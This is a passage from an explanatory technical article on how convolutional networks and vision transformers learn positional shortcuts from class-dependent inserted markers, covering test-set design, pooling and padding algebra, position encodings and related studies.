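# Positional shortcuts in image classification: how convolutional networks and vision transformers learn from the location of an inserted marker

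## What a positional shortcut is and how it is measured

An image classifier is a program trained on pictures that people have labelled to assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. A positional shortcut arises when the program can identify the class from where something lies in the picture, without using what the picture shows. Researchers create such shortcuts deliberately to study them. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) use MNIST, a standard collection of 28×28-pixel images of handwritten digits in ten classes. They insert a 4×4-pixel white square into the images at a position that depends on the digit. For example, the square might be in the top-left corner for zeros, a little further right for ones, and so on through the nines.

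The same square appears in every training image across all ten classes, so its presence does not help identify the digit. Its position identifies the digit because each digit has its square in a different place. A classifier can therefore fit the training labels either by recognising the handwriting or by locating the square, and the labels do not favour either method.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) sorts decision rules by the data on which they succeed. In its example, each image shows either a star or a moon. The stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A classifier could distinguish them by at least three rules: by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by location. Researchers usually test a classifier on images drawn at random from the same source as the training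 images, but all three rules pass that test. Telling the rules apart requires a test set that differs systematically from the training set, such as one with stars and moons in each other's corners. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data and similar test data but fails once an accidental correlation no longer holds. A positional shortcut predicts the class from the location of some content rather than its appearance.

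The definition includes the word "accidental" because location is sometimes a legitimate part of the task. In *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers*, Bruintjes and van Gemert (2025) use the term position bias for the degree to which knowing where objects lie helps a model classify a dataset. Their example of high position bias is SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Each photograph may show several digits, and the task is to name the middle one. A classifier needs location to do this, so using it is not a shortcut. Whether a use of location counts as a shortcut depends on what the task's designer intended.

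### What a marker can reveal: presence, appearance, location

A marker is a small patch or a single pixel that an experimenter inserts into an image. It can carry information about the class in three ways, and many experiments mix them.

The simplest cue a marker can provide is its presence. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. During training, the experimenters add a patch only to images of dogs. They then insert the same patch into test images of ships and count how many ships the model still classifies correctly. A model can exploit this patch by detecting it anywhere in the image.

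When every class has a marker but the markers look different, such as a red dot for cats and a blue dot for trucks, a model can use their appearance. When every class has an identical marker, as with the white squares, location is the only cue the markers provide. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, use just two classes and the same image patch, placed at the top left for one class and at the bottom right for the other. The image contains no other object to recognise, so a model that classifies better than chance must have used location.

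Designs that tie both the marker's position and its colour to the class are harder to interpret. In *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020) replace one pixel in each CIFAR-10 image, enlarged to 224×224. They draw the pixel's coordinates from a bell curve centred on a class-specific point, and its colour from class-specific bell curves. A network that exploits the pixel may be using its position, its colour or both. *Feature blindness* (Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers, 2022) likewise ties a patch of a particular colour to a particular place. Its discussion points out that an image with a patch in one of these places has none in the places associated with other classes, and that these empty places also help identify the class. The same applies to the white squares, and in the digit example nine empty places rule out nine classes.

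The location cue can be the position of the object itself rather than that of an inserted marker. To build the CIFAR-10-Position dataset, Bruintjes and van Gemert shrink each photograph to 16×16 pixels and put it in one corner of a 32×32 frame. For some classes the corner is always the same, and for others it is random.

### Matched, clean and swapped test sets

Researchers check which rule a trained classifier follows by changing the marker in the test images and comparing scores. Studies repeatedly use three versions of these images, though their names vary.

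A matched test set carries the same link between location and class as the training images. High accuracy on it shows only that the classifier learned some rule that fits. A clean test set has no marker, so a high score there requires recognising the object. In a swapped test set, the location cue points to a wrong class. For example, an image of a three has its square where the training images of sevens had theirs. Malhotra and colleagues, in the single-pixel study, call these conditions "Same", "NoPix" and "Diff". Kayhan and van Gemert call their matched and swapped sets "Similar" and "Dissimilar".

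Low accuracy on clean images could mean that the classifier learned nothing about the objects. It could also mean that the classifier learned a good deal about them, but in a form that depends on a marker being somewhere in the image, since every training image had one. Swapped images avoid this ambiguity because they change only the marker's location. With ten equally common classes, random guessing gives 10 per cent accuracy. A classifier that is merely disrupted by a misplaced marker should score near that figure, whereas one that follows the marker will score close to zero. As Malhotra and colleagues point out, accuracy below chance means that the network is systematically predicting some other class. Counting how often the prediction matches the class indicated by the marker's new location gives stronger evidence that the network is following the marker.

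The following table gives the expected scores of four idealised classifiers with ten classes. The correct answer is always the object's true class.

| What the classifier uses | Matched | Clean | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object only | high | high | high |
| The marker's location only | high | about 10% | about 0% |
| Either cue, whichever is available | high | high | in between |
| The object, but only when a marker is present | high | low | high |

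Malhotra and colleagues (2022) use patterns like these to interpret their results, and they add a fourth kind of test image that keeps the non-shape cue but scrambles the object. The equivalent for the white squares would be a square on a meaningless background, scored by how often the classifier's answer matches the square's class. This test distinguishes a classifier that never learned the location rule from one that learned it alongside the object.

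### Accuracy difference

Suhail and Sethi condense the comparison into one number, using the matched and clean sets:

accuracy difference = | accuracy on matched set − accuracy on clean set |

If a classifier scores 98 per cent on matched images and 44 per cent on clean ones, its accuracy difference is 54 percentage points. The loss difference is calculated in the same way but uses cross-entropy, a measure of error that also depends on how much probability the classifier gave to the right class. Larger differences suggest heavier reliance on the marker.

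The number needs some care, as a simple model makes clear. Suppose a classifier goes by location on a share q of the images and by the object on the rest, where it is right with probability a. Suppose also that, on images where it would have gone by location, it is right with probability c once the marker is gone. Then:

matched accuracy = q + (1 − q)a

clean accuracy = qc + (1 − q)a

swapped accuracy = (1 − q)a

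The gap between matched and swapped accuracy is exactly q, the share of images on which location determines the answer. The gap between matched and clean accuracy is q(1 − c), which also depends on what the classifier falls back on when the marker is absent. With q = 0.6 and a = 0.95, matched accuracy is 98 per cent and swapped accuracy is 38 per cent. If the classifier can only guess without the marker (c = 0.1), clean accuracy is 44 per cent and the accuracy difference is 54 points, as in the example above. If it falls back on recognising the object (c = 0.95), clean accuracy is 95 per cent and the accuracy difference shrinks to 3 points, although the marker determines as many answers as before. The model is crude, because real networks weigh cues against each other rather than choosing one per image, but for them too a small accuracy difference does not rule out a strong positional shortcut.

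The absolute value also removes the sign of the difference. A marker that covers part of a digit can make matched images harder to classify than clean ones, but a score of 90 on matched images and 93 on clean ones gives the same 3-point difference as the reverse.

### Convolutional networks

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, and a colour image is three such grids, or channels, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional network processes these grids with filters (or kernels), which are small grids of weights, often 3×3, that are adjusted during training. Each filter slides across the image, and at each position the network multiplies every weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. The sums, arranged by position, form a new grid called a feature map. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) emphasises that each output depends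 on only a few inputs and that the same weights apply at every location. Because the weights are shared, a filter that produces a large sum over the corner of a white square does so wherever the square lies. A layer contains many filters, and their feature maps become the channels for the next layer. Between layers the network applies a simple nonlinear function, typically one that sets negative values to zero.

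Two settings determine how the filter moves. The stride is the distance between neighbouring stops. Padding is a frame of extra values around the grid, most often zeros, which lets the filter's centre reach the outermost pixels. For an input of width i, a filter of width k, padding p on each side and stride s, Dumoulin and Visin give the width of the output as

o = ⌊(i + 2p − k) / s⌋ + 1

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. A 3×3 filter on a 28-pixel digit without padding and with stride 1 gives a feature map 26 wide. One ring of zeros restores the width to 28, and a stride of 2 with the same padding gives 14. The ring of zeros also makes the edge of the image unlike its interior, and one of the main explanations of how convolutional networks read location starts from such border effects.

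Each unit (a single number in a feature map) depends on a limited region of the image, called its receptive field. The receptive field is 3 pixels wide after one 3×3 layer, 5 after two, and 7 after three. Strides make it grow faster, because one step in a later map then corresponds to several pixels of the image. Kayhan and van Gemert note that the receptive field in modern deep networks is typically several times larger than the image.

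A network's classifier head turns the feature maps from the last convolutional layer into one score per class, and its design strongly affects how the network handles location. Suppose the last layer yields 32 feature maps of 7×7. One kind of head flattens them into a list of 32 × 7 × 7 = 1,568 numbers and gives each number its own weight for each class. A strong response at the top left then passes through different weights from the same response at the bottom right, so the head can treat them differently. AlexNet and VGG, two influential older networks, have heads of this type. The other kind uses global pooling, which reduces each feature map to its average or maximum. This leaves 32 numbers, one per map, and discards the arrangement of values within each map. Residual networks (ResNets), among the most common convolutional networks, use global average pooling.

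Some layers inside a network also pool locally, replacing each small window of a feature map with its maximum or average. This shrinks the map and blurs fine differences in position but keeps the rough layout.

### Vision transformers

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, adapted the transformer, an architecture from language processing, to images with as few changes as possible. Their vision transformer cuts the image into square patches that do not overlap. An image of height H and width W, with patches P pixels on a side, gives

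N = HW / P²

patches. A 224×224 image with 16×16 patches has 14 × 14 = 196 of them, and a 28×28 digit with 4×4 patches has 49. The network lists the pixel values of each patch and multiplies the list by a learned matrix, the same one for all patches. The result is a vector of fixed length, the patch token. (These patches are part of the architecture and have nothing to do with the experimenter's marker, though their sizes can interact. A 4×4 square that lines up with a grid of 4×4 patches fills exactly one token, while a square that is out of line can spread over four.)

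The tokens then pass through a series of layers that exchange information between them by self-attention. From each token the layer computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update token i, it takes the dot product of i's query with the key of every token j, divides by the square root of the vectors' length, and converts the results into positive weights that sum to one, using a function called softmax. The output for token i is the average of all the values under those weights. In matrix form, with Q, K and V holding the queries, keys and values and d the length of a query,

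attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Several such operations, called heads, run in parallel, and a small network then processes each token separately. Unlike a convolutional filter, attention links distant patches starting in the first layer.

The attention formula does not use a patch's location. Shuffling the 49 patches of a digit would change the order of the outputs, but each token's output would stay the same. A transformer therefore needs a position encoding, which is any signal that indicates where a patch token lies. Dosovitskiy and colleagues use an absolute position embedding, in which the network learns one vector for each grid location and adds it once, at the input, to the token from that location. The same white square then yields a different token at the top left than at the bottom right.

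Other encodings express the distance between patches instead. *What DINO saw* (Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues, 2026) compares DINOv2 and DINOv3, two vision transformers trained on unlabelled images. DINOv2 has learned absolute embeddings, and DINOv3 has a form of rotary position encoding. A rotary encoding rotates the queries and keys in every attention layer by angles set by each patch's row and column, rather than adding anything to the tokens. The dot product of a rotated query and a rotated key depends on the difference between their angles, and hence on how far apart the two patches are and in which direction. Pawlowsky and colleagues use a third scheme, ALiBi, which lowers the attention score between two patches in proportion to their distance.

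The transformer must also turn many tokens into one prediction. Dosovitskiy and colleagues add a class token, an extra learned vector that does not correspond to any patch. It takes part in attention like the other tokens, and a classifier makes the prediction from its final state. Alternatively, the model can average the final patch tokens and classify the average. Averaging discards the order of the tokens, but it does not remove location information that earlier layers have mixed into them.

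### Equivariance and invariance

Much of the argument about the two architectures turns on what happens when the content of an image moves. Write x for an image, T for a shift by some number of pixels, and f for a layer or a whole network. Then

translation equivariance: f(Tx) = T f(x)

translation invariance: f(Tx) = f(x)

A function is equivariant to shifts if shifting its input shifts its output by the same amount, and invariant if shifting its input leaves its output unchanged. In *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, Cohen and Welling (2016) use a more general definition of equivariance that allows the output to transform differently from the input, or not at all, which makes invariance a special case.

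A convolutional layer with stride 1 is equivariant because its weights are the same at every position. If the white square moves ten pixels to the right, so does the peak in the feature map. Cohen and Welling qualify this with "at least up to edge-effects", since near the border the filter overlaps the padding and content can leave the frame. Larger strides also weaken equivariance. With a stride of 2, a one-pixel shift in the input does not produce an exact shift in the output. Global pooling is invariant to where a peak lies in its feature map, so a stack of perfectly equivariant layers followed by global pooling would be invariant.

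In a vision transformer, the effect of a shift also depends on the patch size. Without a position encoding, shifting the content by exactly one patch width moves each patch's pixels into the neighbouring patch, and attention treats the reordered patches as it treated the originals, provided that no content leaves the frame. A shift of half a patch width divides the same content into different patches and so produces different tokens. Bruintjes and van Gemert therefore argue against measuring a transformer's use of position simply by shifting images and recording the change in accuracy.

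## The case that convolution hides location and position encodings reveal it

When a location rule and an object rule fit the training labels equally well, the labels alone can't determine which one a classifier learns. One explanation of positional shortcuts is based on inductive bias, the term Geirhos and colleagues use for all the assumptions a model brings to its data, including the choice of architecture. Convolution applies the same weights everywhere, so it provides little information about location, whereas a vision transformer adds a position encoding to every patch. If training tends to favor the predictive feature that is easiest to extract, the transformer should readily learn the location rule, and the convolutional network should learn the object rule instead.

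Part of this is algebra, because it concerns how much of a marker's position can reach the output at all.

### What global pooling discards

Take a convolutional network whose layers all have stride 1, and leave the image borders aside. Each unit in the last layer's feature map c depends on a window of the image as wide as the receptive field. Because the network shares its weights across locations, every unit in the map applies the same function to its own window. Call that function φ_c, and write x_u for the window around location u. Global average pooling over M locations gives

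g_c = (1/M) Σ_u φ_c(x_u)

When the image is black except for the white square, some windows contain part or all of the square and the rest are black. Moving the square changes which windows contain it but not the overall collection of window contents, so the sum stays the same. Maximum pooling also gives the same result wherever the square is, because the largest value in a map does not depend on where it occurs. The classifier head therefore receives identical numbers for a square in the zeros' place and a square in the sevens' place, so it must assign both images to the same class. With ten equally common classes, such a network scores exactly 10 per cent however long it trains.

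Adding a digit makes no difference as long as no window contains both the square and part of the digit. After three 3×3 layers the receptive field is 7 pixels wide, so six black pixels between the square and the nearest stroke are enough. The pooled sum then splits into contributions from the digit, the square and the black background, none of which depends on where the square is. The network therefore can't use the square's position and can fit the labels only from the handwriting.

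The argument weakens when a unit's receptive field is large enough to cover both the square and the digit. Such a unit can respond, for example, to a white square above and to the left of a loop. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the image, so the square's position relative to the digit is almost as informative as its position in the frame. Translation invariance does not prevent the network from using this relative position, because it concerns shifts of the whole image and the experimenter moves only the square.

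A defender of the explanation can reply that location is then hard to extract, even if it is possible, because the network has to build the relation between square and digit out of several layers of local filters. This seems to be the most defensible version of the claim, but it still depends on the classifier head. A head that flattens the feature maps can detect a square at the top left very easily. The invariance argument applies to networks with global pooling and gives little reason to expect other networks to resist the positional shortcut.

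### Self-attention without addresses

A similar argument covers a vision transformer without a position encoding. Let X be the matrix of patch tokens, one row per patch, and let P be a permutation matrix, so that PX contains the same rows in a different order. The layer computes queries, keys and values from each row separately, so they change order in the same way. Then

attention(PQ, PK, PV) = softmax(P QKᵀ Pᵀ / √d) PV

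= P softmax(QKᵀ / √d) Pᵀ P V

= P attention(Q, K, V)

The second line holds because softmax treats each row separately and does not depend on the order of the entries. The third holds because PᵀP is the identity matrix. The small network after the attention step processes tokens one at a time, so it also preserves the reordering, as does a stack of layers. Averaging the final tokens removes the order, so the output depends only on which patches the image contains and how many times each appears. A class token gives the same result because it takes a weighted average of the patches, with weights that depend on their contents.

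Suppose a 28×28 digit image is divided into 49 patches, and a white square exactly fills the top-left patch for zeros and the next patch along for ones. Both patches would otherwise be black. For any given digit, placing the square in either position produces the same set of patches, one white and 48 others, so a transformer without a position encoding gives both images identical scores. Its input doesn't indicate which patches are neighbours, so it cannot even relate the square to the digit, as the convolutional network with a large receptive field can.

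A transformer with no position encoding can still pick up positional cues in two ways. If the square covers part of a stroke, a stroke patch disappears from the collection, which reveals a little about where the square fell. The square's alignment with the patch grid reveals more. A square that is one pixel out of line with the grid leaves three white columns in one patch and one in the next, while a square two pixels out of line leaves two in each. Four possible horizontal offsets and four vertical ones give 16 distinguishable sets of fragments, more than the ten needed for ten classes. The transformer could therefore learn a perfect positional shortcut from how the grid cuts the square, without any information about where in the image the square lies. Strided convolutions have a related weakness, because the filter is applied at only some of the pixels.

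### What a position embedding adds

An absolute position embedding gives the transformer the missing information directly. Write E for the matrix that turns the pixels of a patch into a token, and p_i for the learned vector that belongs to cell i. The token from cell i is

z_i = E x_i + p_i

If w is the white patch, its token is E w + p₁ when the square lies in cell 1 and E w + p₂ when it lies in cell 2. The appearance term E w is the same for every class, but the position term differs.

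Averaging these tokens immediately would lose the location again. Every image contains all 49 position vectors, and their sum is always the same. Some layer has to single out the white token before the averaging, and one attention head can do this. Let the class token's query and the patches' keys produce a score that measures brightness, with 10 for a white patch and 0 for a black one. If the other 48 patches are black, softmax gives the white token a weight of

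e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + 48) ≈ 0.998

Strokes reduce the white token's attention weight only slightly. If ten of the patches contain strokes and score 5 each, the white token still has a weight of about 0.94.

The head's output is then close to the value vector of the white token, which is a constant plus a linear function of the position vector for the square's cell. Ten such vectors are almost always linearly independent if they have, say, 64 components. Each class then has a set of weights that, with a bias term to remove the constant, gives 1 for that class's position and 0 for the other nine. Together, these weights form a linear classifier that identifies the class from the square's location. One attention head and one linear layer are enough for the shortcut, while recognising handwriting from 49 fragments generally takes more.

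The example assumes that trained position embeddings distinguish between locations. Ren (2023), in *Masked Jigsaw Puzzle*, projected the learned embeddings of a vision transformer into a few dimensions and found that they were arranged in the same order as the patches in the image, and that a patch's location was easy to read from its embedding.

A fully connected network, or multilayer perceptron, can use location through an even simpler mechanism. Every pixel has its own weight to every unit in the next layer, so a single unit can add up the 16 pixels in one class's square. If access to location alone explained which networks take the positional shortcut, fully connected networks should take it at least as readily as transformers do.

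### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network on their images of stars and moons. They drew one shape per image on a 200×200 canvas, placing it at random within the two quarters reserved for its class. The training set had 2,000 stars and 2,000 moons. For the test set, they drew another 1,000 of each and placed them anywhere on the canvas.

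Both networks classified every training image correctly after five passes through the data. On the test images, the fully connected network, with three layers of 1,024 units, got 51.0 per cent right, and the convolutional network got 100 per cent. The convolutional network had three layers of 5×5 filters with a stride of 2 and 128 channels each, followed by global average pooling and a linear layer. In a footnote, the researchers say that a convolutional network cannot take this shortcut "by design".

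A pure location rule would produce a score of 51 per cent, since half of the scattered stars land in the stars' quarters and half in the moons', but so would guessing. A swapped test set, with every shape in the wrong quarter, would have distinguished between them. No training image had a moon at the top right, and a network with separate weights for each pixel does not transfer what it learns about moons in one place to another. It may also be unclear which rule such a network learned, "top right means star" or "anything of this brightness at the top right is a star", because the two hardly differ on these images.

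The claim that convolution hides location by design fits this convolutional network very well. Its receptive field grows from 5 pixels to 13 and then 29, so each unit covers a small part of the canvas. Global pooling discards the arrangement of the feature maps. Each image contains a single object, so the network cannot measure position relative to a second one, and random placement within the quarters makes any location information that leaks through the strides useless. The algebraic argument that pooling removes location therefore holds almost exactly, except at the borders. AlexNet and VGG flatten their feature maps and meet few of these conditions.

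The convolutional network also had an easy alternative to using location. Moons have fewer white pixels than stars, and this difference survives averaging. The test images changed only the location of the shapes, so the perfect score shows that the network did not use location. However, the network would have scored the same if it could have used location but found area or shape simpler. How easy the alternative is to learn is among the things that vary most between marker experiments.

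### CoordConv

In *An intriguing failing of convolutional neural networks and the CoordConv solution*, Liu, Lehman and colleagues (2018) studied position without objects by training convolutional networks to convert between coordinates and pixels on a 64×64 canvas. In one task, the network receives a pair of coordinates and has to highlight the matching pixel. In the reverse task, it receives an image with one white pixel and has to output the pixel's coordinates. The dataset has 3,136 positions. For a "uniform" split, the researchers held out a random fifth of them for testing. For a "quadrant" split, they trained on three quadrants of the canvas and tested on the remaining one.

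Their remedy, the CoordConv layer, adds two channels to the input of an ordinary convolution. One contains each pixel's row number and the other its column number, both scaled to run from −1 to 1. The layer's response can vary with location unless training sets the weights on these channels to zero, which makes it an ordinary convolution. CoordConv is in effect a fixed, rather than learned, position encoding for convolutional networks.

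| Task and split | Ordinary convolution | CoordConv |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates to pixel, uniform | 86% correct at best | 100% correct |
| Coordinates to pixel, quadrant | almost none correct | 100% correct |
| Pixel to coordinates, uniform | error under half a pixel with a fully connected head; poor with global pooling | generalises well |
| Pixel to coordinates, quadrant | fails with a fully connected head; error of about five pixels with global pooling | fits the test set perfectly |

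An ordinary convolutional network needed about 200,000 parameters and more than an hour of training to reach 86 per cent on the first task, even though the held-out pixels were surrounded by nearby training pixels. CoordConv networks, which receive location as an input, solved the same task with 7,500 parameters in 10 to 20 seconds. This is good evidence for the version of the explanation in which convolution makes location harder to learn.

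It is less clear how far this result applies to positional shortcuts. A classifier that uses a marker's location has to infer position from an image, so the relevant task is predicting a white pixel's coordinates from the image. An ordinary convolutional network ending in fully connected layers did well on the uniform split of that task. A positional shortcut requires much less than half-pixel accuracy, since the classifier only has to distinguish a handful of places. Because those places are the same in training and testing, the usual marker experiment has no counterpart to the quadrant split, on which the same network failed.

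The results with global pooling do not quite fit the algebra either. An exactly invariant network would give the same coordinates for every white pixel. The single answer that best fits the three training quarters would miss the pixels of the fourth by an average of nearly 20 pixels in each direction, but Liu and colleagues reduced the error to around five. Some information about location evidently passed through the pooling, most likely from the image borders. However, the network's performance depended on details such as the number of normalisation layers and the strength of the penalty on large weights.

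Liu and colleagues also tried CoordConv on ordinary photographs. They added one CoordConv layer to ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, and trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Over five runs, the share of images whose correct label was among the network's five best guesses rose by 0.04 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They had expected little improvement, because classification depends mainly on what a picture contains. In object detection, where a network draws boxes around objects, CoordConv improved the overlap between predicted and true boxes by about 24 per cent on scattered MNIST digits. Easy access to coordinates thus changed little when location had little bearing on the answer, so a positional shortcut also requires that location predict the class.

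### A direct comparison of the architectures

Neither of these experiments includes a transformer. The main direct evidence for the explanation comes from the white-square experiments that Suhail, Goel and Sethi presented at a workshop in 2025, and from their three-page follow-up paper, *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)* (2026), in the proceedings of the AAAI artificial intelligence conference. The researchers placed their squares in the images of four datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing, also 28×28), SVHN and CIFAR-10. They trained convolutional networks, fully connected networks, and vision transformers with and without position encodings on the altered images, and compared the networks by accuracy difference.

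The trend was similar on all four datasets. Accuracy was nearly perfect on matched images and much lower on clean ones. Transformers with position encodings had the largest accuracy difference, fully connected networks were in between, and convolutional networks had the smallest difference in both accuracy and loss. Suhail and colleagues give this ranking in their text without numerical accuracies. They suggest that position encodings "inherently reveal" where the squares are and so make the shortcut easy to learn.

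The explanation correctly predicts the top and bottom of the ranking, but the size of the effects fits only its weaker version, in which convolution makes location harder to extract. If convolution hid the square's location, convolutional networks would score about the same with and without the square, apart from any disruption caused by its absence. But the drop on clean images is reported for the experiment as a whole, with convolutional networks dropping least. Small networks trained from scratch also do not usually come close to perfect accuracy on CIFAR-10 by recognising the objects. If the near-perfect accuracy reported on matched images includes the convolutional networks on that dataset, as it appears to, they must have been using the square.

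The fully connected networks are hard to fit into this explanation. They have no position encoding, but they don't need one because every pixel has its own weights. Suhail and colleagues attribute the networks' intermediate result to the lack of strong spatial priors, meaning built-in assumptions about how nearby pixels relate. That may explain why these networks did worse than convolutional ones, but not why they did better than transformers, which have to single out the white token before they can use its position. Some other difference between the networks must contribute, such as how quickly each learns to recognise the objects.

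The accuracy difference cannot isolate such causes because, as in the simple model given earlier, it also depends on how well a network recognises the objects once the marker is gone. Transformers may rely more on location, have learned less about the objects, or both. A swapped test set would separate these possibilities, but the comparison did not include one.

The researchers also built a second shortcut, in which the brightness of a fixed image region depends on the class. This would be a useful control because the region's location is the same for all classes, so a position encoding should give the transformer a smaller advantage in exploiting the cue. If transformers were still the most susceptible by the same margin, something other than the position encoding would probably be the cause. The AAAI version describes the brightness shortcut but reports results only for the positional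 one.

That version also omits many of the details needed to apply the algebra, including the depth of the networks, the transformer's patch size, the convolutional network's padding, and whether that network ends in global pooling or flattens its feature maps. It doesn't report how many times the researchers trained each network, so readers can't judge how much of the ranking is due to chance. The choice between pooling and flattening matters most, because if the convolutional network flattened its feature maps, the invariance argument never applied to it, and its better performance needs a different explanation.

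### Transformers without position encodings

Removing the position encoding is the most informative part of the experiment, because it changes the one component that is supposed to reveal the marker's location. The published accounts of the outcome conflict. In the results section of the AAAI version, Suhail and colleagues report that transformers without position encodings did better than those with them and came much closer to convolutional networks. In the conclusion, they likewise describe transformers with position encodings as the most reliant on the shortcut. But in their abstract, they write that transformers, "particularly those without positional encodings", almost entirely ignore the distinctive features of the image when a shortcut is present.

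The two statements cannot both be right if they concern the same measurements. The results section and the conclusion agree with each other and explicitly discuss both kinds of transformer, so they probably deserve more weight than the abstract. The sentence in the abstract may be a mistake or left over from an earlier draft. It already appears in one abstract of the 2025 workshop paper, while another abstract of that paper makes the claim about transformers in general and doesn't mention position encodings.

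Even on the favourable reading, the result does not fully match the algebra. A transformer that receives only a collection of patches cannot use the location of a square that lines up with the patch grid and covers a blank cell, so it should resist the shortcut at least as well as a convolutional network. Suhail and colleagues report that such a transformer came close, but the convolutional networks still resisted the shortcut best.

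Misalignment between the squares and the patch grid could account for the remaining difference. If the ten squares fall at different offsets from the grid, it cuts them into different fragments, which a transformer could use to identify the class even without position encodings. The AAAI version gives neither the squares' coordinates nor the patch size, so this is a guess. Alternatively, the transformer may ignore location and have learned object features that work only when one of the 49 tokens is fully white. Accuracy would then drop considerably on clean images but not on swapped ones.

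An experimenter could easily check both possibilities by aligning all ten squares with the grid, keeping them off the object, and removing the position encoding. If the transformer's matched and swapped accuracies were then equal, location must have reached the output through the encoding. If they differed, location would still be reaching the output some other way.

### Learning rate and length of training

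The learning rate sets how far training moves the weights at each step. Suhail and colleagues trained their networks at several learning rates and found much larger accuracy differences at high rates. They suggest that a network trained at a high rate converges quickly on easily learned patterns, including shortcuts, while a low rate gives it time to learn a wider range of features. They also report that prolonged training on images with the shortcut strengthens the model's reliance on it and makes it hard for the model to recover.

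The ranking depends on the learning rate. In their abstract, the researchers report only that convolutional networks don't pick up the shortcut "entirely" at lower learning rates, so the networks may still learn part of it. An architecture that hid location would hide it at any learning rate. The reported behavior could well come from an architecture that only makes location harder to extract, so that the network learns the shortcut late at a low rate and early at a high one.

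The two training effects may also be one effect. If the researchers varied the learning rate but kept the number of training steps fixed, the networks with low rates changed their weights less in total, much as if training had stopped early. A small accuracy difference would then partly reflect unfinished training. Comparing networks at equal accuracy on the matched set would help separate the effect of learning rate from that of unfinished training, though near-perfect accuracy on that set leaves little room for such differences.

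Barsbey (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found the opposite relationship. On Double MNIST, a dataset with a deliberately misleading correlation, networks trained at higher learning rates were more accurate on test images and tended to be more robust to the misleading cue. That cue is not a marker whose position depends on the class, so the two findings do not directly contradict each other. Still, they make it hard to treat "high learning rates favour shortcuts" as a general rule, and harder to use it to explain why one architecture resists shortcuts better than another.

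### Images reconstructed from the trained networks

Suhail and colleagues also compared the networks visually. Their method, network inversion, uses a trained classifier to generate images that it would assign to a given class, to try to recover something like the training data. Images reconstructed from the convolutional networks retained some features of the original objects. Those from the transformers consisted almost entirely of the shortcut pattern, and those from the fully connected networks fell between the two. The accuracy differences follow the same order.

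The agreement is some evidence, because reconstruction does not use the clean test set and so avoids its ambiguities. But reconstruction is ambiguous too, because inversion finds images that are sufficient for a class. If a white square in the right place is enough for a transformer to classify an image as a seven, the reconstruction need not contain a seven, even if the transformer would recognise one. The reconstructions therefore show that the square's location had become a sufficient cue for the transformers, but not how much it would influence them when the image also contains a clearly written digit of another class. For the convolutional networks, traces of the object suggest that the square alone was less often sufficient. This could be because location was harder for them to extract, or because they had become better at recognising the objects.

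## The case that convolutional networks read location from image borders

The argument that global pooling discards location assumes that the same collection of windows surrounds a marker wherever it lies. This assumption fails near the edges of an image, where some windows are missing and others contain padding. A second explanation of positional shortcuts is that convolutional networks can learn location from these differences, so sharing weights across positions does not prevent the shortcut. Kayhan and van Gemert made this case in 2020, and several groups have since tested parts of it.

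### A filter that pushes content off the edge

A row of five pixels, x₁ to x₅, is enough to show the effect. A filter of width 3 with weights f₋₁, f₀ and f₁ gives

y_t = f₋₁ x_{t+1} + f₀ x_t + f₁ x_{t−1}

Let f₁ be 1 and the other two weights 0. Then y_t = x_{t−1}, so the filter copies the row one step to the right. Zero padding supplies the missing value x₀ = 0. Circular padding takes it from the other end of the row, so that x₀ = x₅. Now put a single 1, called an impulse, at one end or the other:

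| Padding | Input | Output | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 |
| Zero | 0 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 |
| Circular | 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 |
| Circular | 0 0 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 |

With zero padding, the impulse at the left end moves to position 2 and survives. The impulse at the right end would move to position 6, which is outside the output, so it is lost. Maximum pooling therefore returns 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, although the filter has the same weights everywhere. Average pooling would return 0.2 and 0. Circular padding brings the lost impulse back at the left end, so both cases give the same pooled result.

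This filter separates position 5 from the rest but gives the same pooled output for the first four positions. A network with more filters can do better. Suppose it has four channels that shift the row by one, two, three and four steps, which it can build by stacking the one-step filter. An impulse at position p survives a shift of s steps only if p + s ≤ 5:

| Position of the impulse | Pooled outputs of the four channels |
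|---|---|
| 1 | 1 1 1 1 |
| 2 | 1 1 1 0 |
| 3 | 1 1 0 0 |
| 4 | 1 0 0 0 |
| 5 | 0 0 0 0 |

The four pooled numbers are now enough to distinguish all five positions, and a linear layer can assign each position its own class. Global pooling discards the spatial arrangement of each feature map, but the network has already encoded location as a pattern across channels.

The shifts require depth, because a layer of width-3 filters moves content by only one pixel. In the digit experiment, the pooling argument therefore still holds for a network with three 3×3 layers and stride 1 when two white squares are on the top edge of the image, at least six pixels from the left and right borders, and share no window with the digit. This network cannot tell the squares' classes apart by location, but a deeper network or one with strides could.

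Padding can also mark the border directly. On a white background, a unit at the edge receives zeros that no interior unit receives. On a black background, the first layer can't distinguish padding from image because both are zero. But most convolutional layers add a learned constant, the bias. A positive bias makes the black background non-zero in the first feature map, while the padding around that map is still zero, so the second layer can detect the border.

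### Valid, same and full convolution

How strongly the borders affect the output depends on where the filter is applied. Kayhan and van Gemert compare three conventions for a filter of width 2k + 1 on a row of n pixels. Valid convolution uses only positions where the whole filter fits inside the row, giving n − 2k outputs. Same convolution centres the filter on every pixel, with k padded values at each end, and gives n outputs. Full convolution uses every position where the filter overlaps at least one pixel, with 2k padded values at each end, and gives n + 2k outputs.

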